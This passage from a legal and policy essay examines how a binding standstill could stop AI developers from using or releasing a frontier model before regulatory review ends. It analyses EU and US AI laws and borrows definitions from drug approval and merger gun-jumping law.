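# Preventing Partial Implementation of an AI System Before Regulatory Review Is Complete

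## What can happen between filing and approval

Some products, such as airliners and medicines, cannot legally be sold until a public authority has examined and approved them. Researchers and legislators have proposed similar rules for the most capable AI systems. A developer would file a finished system with a reviewer for testing and could not release it until the reviewer approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed American proposal that borrows from the certification of aircraft designs, calls this approval regulation. Under its definition, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

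A developer can start using an AI system before approval because the system already works on the day of filing. Unlike an aircraft maker waiting to certify its one prototype, a developer with enough servers can offer its system to a million people that same evening. It can also put the system to work inside the company without anyone outside noticing. The *review period* is the time between filing and the reviewer's decision. A *standstill* is a legal duty not to carry out the reviewed act during that period. *Partial implementation* means carrying out part of the act, or gaining part of its effect, before approval.

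Designers of such schemes have known about this problem for some time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which discusses government licences for AI, notes that before wide release developers often use models internally, have crowdworkers test them and deploy them on a smaller scale, which blurs the line between development and deployment. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among the five main challenges to its own scheme.

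A *model* is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. An *API* (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back while the model stays on the developer's servers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add a skill. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time; several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training.

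### Approval, notification and disclosure

Approval rules are easy to confuse with notification and disclosure rules, which are weaker but also apply before release. Under an approval rule, the developer may not act until the reviewer agrees. Under a notification rule, the developer tells an authority about its current or planned actions and may then go ahead, unless the law adds a waiting period. Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes information and can release the system the same day, without needing an official's decision.

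*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares several American laws and bills, which illustrate disclosure, notification and approval. California's SB 53 requires disclosure, in the form of a transparency report that developers must publish before they deploy a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has a similar duty and adds a form of notification, since large developers must register with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to approval. It would prohibit deployment by developers that do not comply with a government evaluation programme. But because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, the prohibition would not apply to a company that kept its model in-house, however heavily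 it used the model.

Drug law took decades to move from the weak end of this range to the strong end. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that its own laboratory had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died before inspectors retrieved the rest. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. A 1962 law extended that to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

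### A 60-day review and four early uses

Suppose that a developer files a frontier model for a 60-day review. The model works, competitors are close behind, and the developer would rather not leave it idle. From day 0 it wants to

- (a) let 5,000 staff use the model for coding,
- (b) have the model generate training data for its successor,
- (c) give 50 companies access through an API, and
- (d) release the model to 1% of its 500 million users.

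Coding by staff and the production of training data are both *internal use*, meaning that the developer's own staff or software uses the system for more than testing it. The 50 companies would get *early API access*, and the release to 1% of users is the first step of a *staged rollout*, in which that share grows over time.

Using the system for coding speeds up the developer's work and provides critical feedback from 5,000 demanding users. This is now common practice at AI companies. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The risk comes mostly from permissions, because staff may use a version with fewer safeguards than the public one and may let it read and change the company's own code.

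The developer can also use the filed model to generate training data, which is a less visible and possibly larger gain. The model writes worked solutions, conversations or graded examples, and the developer trains the next model on them. The next model picks up some of the filed model's ability and is ready sooner. It may also inherit faults, including those the reviewer is still looking for. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, meaning that a company's private use of its best system shapes what it later releases and when.

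The 50 API customers bring revenue, signed contracts and reports from real business use. They may also build the model into their own products, in which case far more than 50 people could depend on it, and the developer may not know how many. Unless contracts limit this, the reviewer can't infer much about exposure from the number of customers.

A rollout to one percent of 500 million people reaches 5 million. The developer learns how the model behaves in real use and gains publicity and some income. It can also reasonably defend the rollout as a safety measure, because a small release can reveal faults that laboratory tests missed while exposing fewer people to them. The objection is that those 5 million people become part of a test before anyone independent has decided that it is acceptable.

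### What early use can damage

The most obvious damage is direct harm to people during the review period, and it grows with the number of users. If, for illustration, one person's use of the model on one day has a one-in-a-million chance of going seriously wrong, the staged rollout's 300 million person-days of use over 60 days would cause about 300 serious failures before the reviewer decides anything. The 5,000 staff would produce 300,000 person-days in the same period, with 0.3 expected failures. But a headcount understates the risk of internal use, because failures can differ in size. A bad answer to a member of the public usually hurts one person, while a bad change to the developer's infrastructure could affect every customer.

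Thalidomide shows that a reviewer's correct decision can come too late to prevent harm. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to pass the American application for the drug, which turned out to cause birth defects. But while the application was pending, the applicant gave the drug to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental product. *Certified Safe* notes that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

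Another kind of damage outlasts a refusal. Leaked weights are the extreme case. *Certified Safe* explains that a trained model's weights are a single computer file, and that whoever obtains it is in much the same position as the developer, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A reviewer's order cannot bring the copies back. A standstill on use gives only limited protection, because thieves can also take a model that nobody is using yet. That is one reason *Certified Safe* recommends that oversight begin before training. Early use probably still adds to the danger, because more machines hold the weights and more people can reach them. Other lasting effects include a successor already trained on the filed model's output and customers who have reorganised their work around the system.

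Early use also puts pressure on the reviewer. A refusal on day 0 delays the developer, but by day 60 it takes a product away from 5 million people and 50 companies, some of whom will complain publicly. The reviewer then has to justify the refusal by pointing to a harm that has not happened, while the developer can use its own data to argue that two months passed without a disaster. This argument about incentives has had little chance to be tested in AI, because US regulators have had no general power to refuse a frontier model. Still, it suggests that a standstill protects the quality of the decision as well as the public.

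How far the developer could reverse each act after a refusal varies a good deal:

| Early use | What the developer can stop at once | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Coding by 5,000 staff | Staff access | Code that the model wrote, which engineers can find and replace only if they kept track of it |
| (b) Training data for a successor | Generation of more data | The data itself, and whatever a successor has already learned from it |
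| (c) API access for 50 companies | Access, by closing the API | Outputs that customers stored, and products that no longer work without the model |
| (d) Release to 1% of users | Access for all 5 million people | Harm already done, and outputs that users copied or acted on |

A rule that looked only at how many people each of the four acts reaches would get their order of reversibility almost backwards. The staged rollout reaches the most people, but the developer can switch it off in minutes. The use of the training data may be the hardest act to reverse, even though it reaches nobody outside the company. Developers have no dependable way to delete what a trained model learned from a particular set of data, so they would have to go back to an earlier version and train again.

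Even so, a ban on all four acts is not obviously right. Waiting sixty days delays the system's benefits, and if the review finds nothing wrong, the only gain is reassurance. Early users can also find faults, or use a capable model to repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers have the same tool. It is harder to decide which acts a reviewer can safely permit, at what size and under what conditions.

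### Three older fields with the same problem

Merging companies quickly mix their staff, customer lists and trade secrets, and a court that later finds the merger unlawful can seldom separate the companies again. The United States and the European Union therefore require the parties to large deals to notify the authorities and wait. They penalise *gun-jumping*, which means combining the businesses or taking control before notification or clearance.

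Nobody can find out what a drug does to people without giving it to people, so drug law permits some use of an unapproved product in clinical trials. The law keeps that use small at first, lets it grow in phases as results come in, and allows the FDA to impose a *clinical hold*, an order that delays or suspends all or part of a trial.

Technology can leave a country without being shipped, as when a visiting engineer reads a design and takes the knowledge home. US export control rules therefore treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*.

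### The position in the United States

In the United States, review of frontier models before release is voluntary as of December 2026. The main text is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The framework applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a May draft already excluded that, and the final version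 cut government access from 90 days to 30.

In the running case, the framework would let the government look at the model before the 50 companies got it, if the developer agreed. The order's description of the framework includes no request that the developer stop coding with the model or training a successor on its output in the meantime. The details are hard to check because the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

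Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on audits and internal controls. Duball described the accord as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the signatories agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to delay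 a release until an audit is complete.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger proposals before Congress, all of which would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, which could cover the coding and the training data. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so practice may be less voluntary than the text of the order suggests. But informal pressure does not define the forbidden act, set a deadline or provide a procedure for asking permission. A binding standstill for American frontier models has yet to be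 designed, and most of the remaining questions concern how to draft it.

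## Checking what current AI rules forbid before a review ends

Anyone drafting a standstill for a general-purpose model should know that, as of December 2026, the law forbids very little before a review ends. No EU or American AI law in force makes the developer wait for an outside reviewer's approval before using or releasing the model. Several laws require documents before release, and some apply to internal use, but a developer that prepares its documents early can meet nearly all of these duties on day 0.

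The details still matter because new bills copy old definitions. Most AI rules attach their duties to a word such as "deploy", and that word determines which of the four acts in the running case the rule covers. Drafters choose separately whether the developer must then wait for anything, and that choice is easy to overlook.

### Placing on the market and putting into service

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate duties for models and systems. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface, tools and connections to other software. The duties for models begin when the provider, usually the developer, places the model on the market. The duties for systems can also begin when the provider puts the system into service.

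"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time. The provider must be acting commercially, but the supply can be free, and the Act sets no minimum number of users. API access for the 50 companies would count if even one of them were in the EU. So would the release to 1% of users, unless the developer excluded users in the EU. A small first stage therefore triggers the same duties as a full release once it reaches one user in the EU.

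"Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the Union. Kwon and Casper read the phrase as covering internal deployment, in which case the coding by staff would count, at least for staff who work in the EU. The practical effect is small because the demanding duties for systems apply to *high-risk* ones. The Act defines that category largely by purpose, and the listed uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan, but not writing software.

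The Act comes closer to a standstill rule for high-risk systems. Before placing one on the market or putting it into service, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this check itself, without outside approval. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

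Article 46 allows a *derogation*, meaning permission to start before the assessment is complete. A national market surveillance authority can grant it for a limited period, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. Losing ground to a competitor would not qualify. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start first and request permission during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all results and outputs. This duty matters to drafters because it covers what early use has already produced. A similar rule in the running case would make the developer stop generating training data for the successor and discard what it had already generated.

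The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Its duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a drafter will find the current dates in the amended text.

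### Where research ends under the EU Act

The developer in the running case might reply that its staff are still testing the model. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this may not help a company that already uses the model for real work, because the exclusion covers only work done before any deployment, internal or external. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules, so the developer could not avoid the Act by calling a release to 5 million people a test.

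Article 2(6) excludes AI that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". In Kwon and Casper's reading, this covers things like models that researchers build specifically to study a safety problem, but speeding up commercial model development should not qualify. The word "sole" supports this reading, since a model that its developer has filed for release has another purpose.

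Generating training data for the successor is harder to classify. The developer could argue that this is part of developing the successor, which is not yet on the market, so Article 2(8) excludes the whole activity. The opposing argument is that the filed model is already doing productive work, whatever stage the successor has reached. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that one use can be both operational and part of development, and they describe key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

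According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use normally involves connecting the model to tools and company infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would be subject to the Act's duties for models. But the recital adds that these duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights.

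Whether that exception covers the coding by 5,000 staff depends on what the model writes. It probably applies to internal scheduling tools, but the company would have trouble calling the model's work inessential if it writes most of the code behind the company's public products. A recital guides interpretation but does not itself create duties, so a regulator has a weak basis for ordering a developer to stop.

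### What the EU Code of Practice requires at release

Developers of general-purpose models can show they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter concerns *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. They must also evaluate the model again when the compute used to train or run it, or its access to tools, crosses certain thresholds.

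The most detailed document under the Code is the Model Report, which contains evaluation results and a description of what the model can do. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company has to produce it only if it places the model on the market. While a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of any serious incidents. In the running case, the EU's AI Office could therefore learn far more about the model once 50 customers had it than while 5,000 staff were using it.

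The Code leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It usefully requires preparation before release, but it does not create a review period. A provider that has done this preparation and written its report can release the model without asking the AI Office to approve its conclusion.

### "Deploy" in state and federal law

The main trigger word in American laws is "deploy". Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, to deploy is to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, change, copy or build into other software (*California SB 53 September 2025*, from AGORA's legislation database, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

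Neither of the newer laws applies yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) identifies a common template in the three laws. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center) goes further and calls them an apparently intentional, coordinated set. Any gap in California's definition therefore reappears in the other two.

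Under this definition, the API access and the staged rollout are deployment. The coding and the training data are not, because no third party gets the model. But none of the three laws defines "third party", so this could be disputed if some of the 5,000 people work for a contractor or a sister company.

All three laws also exclude access that a developer gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, and Illinois adds "researching". Without an exclusion like this, hiring an outside laboratory to look for dangerous abilities would count as deployment. The developer could also claim that the exclusion covers the 50 companies, but evaluation is hardly the primary purpose if they use the model to serve their own customers and send back an occasional comment. However, the laws do not specify whether the developer's purpose or the companies' purpose counts, and a contract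 that pays the companies to report faults could make it much harder to tell whether the exclusion applies.

A 2025 version of New York's bill, published by the State Legislature, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to others, with an exception for what was reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model. The coding by staff would have counted as deployment, and the training data probably would have too, because the exception covered work on the filed model itself and the data is for a different one. The final law dropped the words about use. A drafter who wants to cover internal use can borrow them, but would need to add limits so that they don't cover every experiment.

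The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would ban deployment, which it defines by access "outside the custody of the developer". That probably includes API access, since customers outside the company can use the model even though the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the wording leaves some doubt. The ban would not apply to a company that keeps its model in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that other duties in the bill would. All covered developers would have to join the evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

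A later federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" almost exactly as California does, with a reference to interstate or foreign commerce. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the bill would turn the states' approach into a single federal framework and override other state law. Any one state would then find it harder to fix a gap in the definition.

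The bill is some way from becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It draws on a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A month later, another member wanted a September committee session on the bill and new language about containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

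### Duties that reach internal use

Internal use is not deployment under the state laws, but they still address it. SB 53 requires a *large frontier developer*, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The RAISE Act has the same requirement, and the Illinois law will have it from 2028.

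None of these laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to the length or volume of use, how deeply the company has integrated the model, or how much it relies on the model's output. Use by 5,000 people for coding from day 0 would seem extensive on any of these measures. Generating training data is a less clear case, because a handful of engineers could run the whole job while the model produced billions of words, which would seem like light use by headcount but heavy use by computing.

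Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a 60-day review could begin and end between two summaries. In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, find no mechanism in SB 53 or the RAISE Act for checking whether a summary matches what happens inside the company.

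A developer's duty to comply with its own framework may help delay internal use until a review ends. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep staff off a new model until an outside reviewer has finished. Using the model for coding on day 0 would then violate SB 53, because it would break the developer's own published rule. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over the same kind of failure. This is the closest the state laws come to a binding pause on internal use, but each company decides whether to make the promise. A company can also withdraw it, since SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, and that provision doesn't require advance notice.

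New York and Illinois add a broader trigger. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. "Operate" seems to cover all four acts in the running case, including the one involving the training data. The statement is modest, however. New York requires the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people. One filing covers the whole company and includes no test results for a particular model. The wording is still a useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can require a company to complete a step before operating a model internally.

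The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws on internal use. A large developer's framework would have to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model at all, not just whether to use it "extensively". The developer would also have to send summaries of internal risk to the Commerce Department about every three months. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. That assessment would expressly include internal use.

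The outside organisation would report at least every six months and would largely set its own schedule. The bill does not require a favourable report before internal use begins, so the developer could begin coding on day 0 and receive the next scheduled assessment long after day 60. A separate part of the bill would allow emergency orders, but only after an official found an imminent catastrophic risk.

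### Duties that come before release

All three state laws require a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" any act that counts as deployment. The report lists the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Because "concurrently" is enough, there is no waiting period. The developer in the running case could publish the report at noon on day 0 and open the API in the same minute, and no official would have to read the report first.

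The FRONTIER Act uses the same timing and adds a clause on confidential deployment. A developer could delay publishing its report when customers are under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security", if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time access began. It would then publish the report when the model first went to customers without such obligations.

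This could matter for the 50 companies. The developer could plausibly rely on the clause if it gave them the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools, though ordinary commercial secrecy would not seem to be enough. The public might then not learn about the model for months. An official would at least know about it, which would give a reviewer some help in tracking early access but would not delay that access.

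The Risk Evaluation bill does prohibit deployment, but as Kwon and Casper describe it, only by developers that fail in their duty to take part and provide materials. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model before the government reached a conclusion. To create a standstill, the bill would also need to require developers to wait for a decision or for the end of a fixed period before deploying.

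The 30-day government preview in the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, although the administration had considered something firmer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett on releasing powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, prompted that discussion.

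The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before public release, according to CSIS. The government's June 2026 directive on foreign access to two Anthropic models was compulsory, but it was based on export control and applied according to citizenship.

There is a political reason the states stopped at disclosure. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that the most burdensome American proposals failed, while modest laws that mirrored what companies already did passed. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act at some point required outside evaluation, but the enacted versions did not. Illinois kept an annual outside audit, starting in 2028, but the audit covers compliance with the law, not whether a particular model may be released. A standstill would therefore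 need support that legislators have so far been reluctant to give, although most of those votes came before the events of 2026.

### Unclear scope across four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared the EU Act and its Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Risk Evaluation bill, and found that all four have gaps in their coverage of internal systems. They trace the unclear scope to research exemptions with unclear limits, definitions of deployment that leave out internal use, and rules that let companies set their own thresholds. They attribute these problems to legislators borrowing from product law, where a company develops something and then sells it, and the sale is easy to see.

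The study is a close reading of legal texts as of January 2026, so it shows where a company could argue that a duty does not apply, but not how often companies do so. The texts also differ more than the shared verdict suggests. The Risk Evaluation bill's ban does not cover purely internal use at all, and closing that gap would need a new prohibition. California imposes duties, but their threshold is vague. Regulators could fix that with a definition, for example by counting users, hours of operation or computing power.

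### Models below the compute threshold

These definitions don't help if the law doesn't cover the model. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less.

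If the developer in the running case had used 8 × 10^25 operations, the state laws would not require a transparency report before the API opened. The laws' duties on internal use would not cover this model either, though they might still apply to the company's other models. The model could be as capable as a rival's model above the compute threshold.

Better training methods make this problem worse over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in the first year, an equally capable model would take 10^26 in the second and about 3 × 10^25 in the third. It would then fall outside the law's scope without being any safer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, so a downward trend is realistic, though the rate here is invented.

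Regulators may also find it hard to tell which models a law covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider relying on those estimates could wrongly conclude that a law applied, and only the company would have the records to check.

The state laws count the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning or other material changes, but they do not mention computing that another model uses to produce the successor's training data. If that data lets the successor reach the same ability with a shorter training run, the successor could be more capable than its counted computing suggests. A regulator might argue that generating the data is part of the training run, but the text does not make that clear.

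The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Raising it can make sense, because abilities that once seemed dangerous can become ordinary as defences improve. But the official must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

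The EU presumes systemic risk above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate smaller models, a flexibility that CSIS contrasts with the American bills. The notice requirement is useful for a standstill because it depends on training, so the notice can reach the authority before anyone uses the model. The June 2026 order instead selects models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. These tests track the danger more closely than compute does, but somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the rule applies. A standstill could use a low compute threshold to require notice and a capability test to decide which models must wait.

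### The four acts under each rule

The table covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, by a developer that is large enough for every duty to apply and has some customers and users in the EU. It shows the New York and Illinois laws as they apply from January 2027, and the two federal bills as they would apply if Congress passed them unchanged.

| Rule | (a) Coding by 5,000 staff | (b) Training data for a successor | (c) API access for 50 companies | (d) Release to 1% of users |
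| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Allowed; duties for the model depend on how essential the coding is to its products | Allowed; unclear whether this is use or excluded development | Allowed with a Model Report under the Code; no approval needed | Same as (c) |
| California SB 53 | Allowed, unless the developer's own framework forbids it; periodic risk summaries | Same as (a), if this counts as internal use | Allowed with a transparency report; no report if the main purpose is evaluation | Allowed with a transparency report |
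| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a company disclosure statement on file | Same as (a) | As in California, with the disclosure statement | As in California, with the disclosure statement |
| Illinois law | Allowed with a disclosure statement; framework duty only from 2028 | Same as (a) | As in New York, but access mainly for research is also exempt | As in New York |
| Risk Evaluation bill (2025) | Allowed; the developer must join the programme and supply materials on request | Same as (a) | Forbidden unless the developer complies with the programme | Same as (c) |
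| Executive order of June 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Allowed; the government gets an earlier look if the developer agrees | Same as (c) |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Allowed; risk summaries and regular outside assessment | Same as (a), if this counts as internal use | Allowed with a report, which can stay confidential for security reasons | Allowed with a public report |

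## Defining the forbidden act with the help of merger law

A binding standstill must define the act that has to wait. "Deploy", as the state AI laws define it, leaves out two of the four acts in the running case. Merger law is a better place to start. Companies that have agreed to merge must plan the merger while an authority reviews it, and some of that planning closely resembles merging. The EU and the United States have each drawn a line between planning and merging, and well-advised companies have tested those lines for years.

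### The European standstill

The EU's rule comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the Merger Regulation. It applies to large "concentrations", which include both mergers and takeovers. A concentration arises when control of a company changes on a lasting basis. Control means being able to exercise "decisive influence" over the company through shares, assets, contracts or any other means.

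Article 4(1) requires the companies to notify the European Commission before they implement a concentration. Article 7(1) forbids them to implement it before notification or before clearance. So a buyer may not take over first and file later. If an AI standstill began only on the day of filing, the developer in the running case could let its 5,000 staff use the model for three months, file it, and then wait out the 60 days without breaking any rule.

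Article 7(2) makes an exception for takeovers on a stock exchange, where a buyer collects shares from many sellers. The buyer may acquire the shares before approval if it notifies the Commission without delay and doesn't vote them. It can ask permission to vote if this is necessary to maintain the value of its investment. The exception separates holding something from using it, and this distinction is helpful for AI. A developer could install a finished model on the servers that will later serve customers and keep the service closed until approval.

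Article 7(3) allows derogations, which a company can request at any time, even before notification or after the transaction. The company must give reasons. The Commission weighs the delay's effects on the companies and third parties against the threat to competition, and it can attach conditions. This is more permissive than Article 46 of the AI Act, which allows derogations only for exceptional reasons such as public security. Under the merger wording, a developer could argue that it would lose customers by waiting, though the reviewer could still decide that the danger outweighed that loss.

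The Regulation also has two provisions against splitting up a deal. Under Recital 20, transactions are treated as a single concentration if they are "linked by condition". Under Article 5(2), the Commission adds up purchases between the same parties over two years when it works out whether a deal is large enough to review, so a buyer can't avoid review by acquiring a company in parts.

### The American waiting period

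The central sentence of the American law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, forbids anyone to acquire another company's voting securities or assets, "directly or indirectly", until both sides have filed and a waiting period has expired (text reproduced in Applied Antitrust's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*). The sentence contains no word like "implement", so read literally, it might not cover a buyer who starts running the target company without having bought any shares.

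US agencies deal with this through *beneficial ownership*. Whether the Act applies depends on what the buyer would "hold" after the deal, and its implementing rules define holding as beneficial ownership. Roughly, a buyer has beneficial ownership once it is in an owner's position, for example by making the owner's decisions or bearing the owner's gains and losses, even if legal title has not transferred.

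The test of whether a party has become the owner too early does not carry over well to AI, because the developer already owns the model outright on day 0. The European wording needs less adjustment, because a drafter can replace "change of control" with some other change and keep the rest.

### Ernst & Young and the end of an old alliance

The leading European case on preparation began in Denmark. In 2013 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to merge with KPMG's Danish companies, which belonged to the international KPMG network under a 2010 cooperation agreement. The Danish companies gave notice to leave the network as soon as they had signed the merger agreement, before the Danish competition authority had cleared the merger. The authority later decided that giving notice had been early implementation. Ernst & Young challenged that decision in a Danish court, which asked the EU's Court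 of Justice what Article 7(1) means.

In May 2018 the Court of Justice found no breach, though the authority had a reasonable case. The Danish companies gave notice to leave their network only because of the merger, their clients and competitors could all see it, and they could not easily take it back. Lexxion's *Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet* records the Court's holding that companies implement a concentration only through something that, "in fact or in law, contributes to the change in control" of the target. A partial contribution is enough, but leaving the network gave Ernst & Young no influence over the Danish companies, which remained independent.

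Chambers' *CJEU guidance in merger cases* explains that, under the Court's ruling, ending such an agreement is lawful even if doing so is ancillary or preparatory to the merger, and whether or not it is likely to affect the market. Kramer Levin's *Merger Control Alert* notes that the Danish companies had to give six months' notice, so waiting for clearance first would have made them miss the planned closing date.

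The Commission had once used a wider test. When the German media groups Bertelsmann and Kirch were acquiring joint control of the pay-TV company Premiere, they began using Premiere to market Kirch's decoder, the d-box, before clearance. According to Competition Policy International (2019), the Commission called this partial implementation, partly because the marketing was an immediate result of the merger agreement and one of the merger's substantial competitive consequences. Under that test the Danish companies might well have lost, since their notice was also an immediate result of a merger agreement.

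The AI equivalent of the Danish notice would be an announcement by a developer on day 0 that it will shut down its current model on day 61. The developer would make the announcement only because it expects approval for the new model, and doing so would put pressure on the reviewer. But nobody would use the new model any earlier. The announcement would be lawful under the Ernst & Young test, and I think a standstill should allow it, because a rule against using the new model is a clumsy way to protect users of the old one.

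A narrow test is also less risky in merger law than it would be in AI law, because competition law separately prohibits many harmful agreements between companies and can still reach conduct that the standstill leaves out. Much less other law would cover conduct left out of an AI standstill. The test has lasted in merger law, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) still cites Ernst & Young for the definition of implementation.

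### Altice and the power to say no

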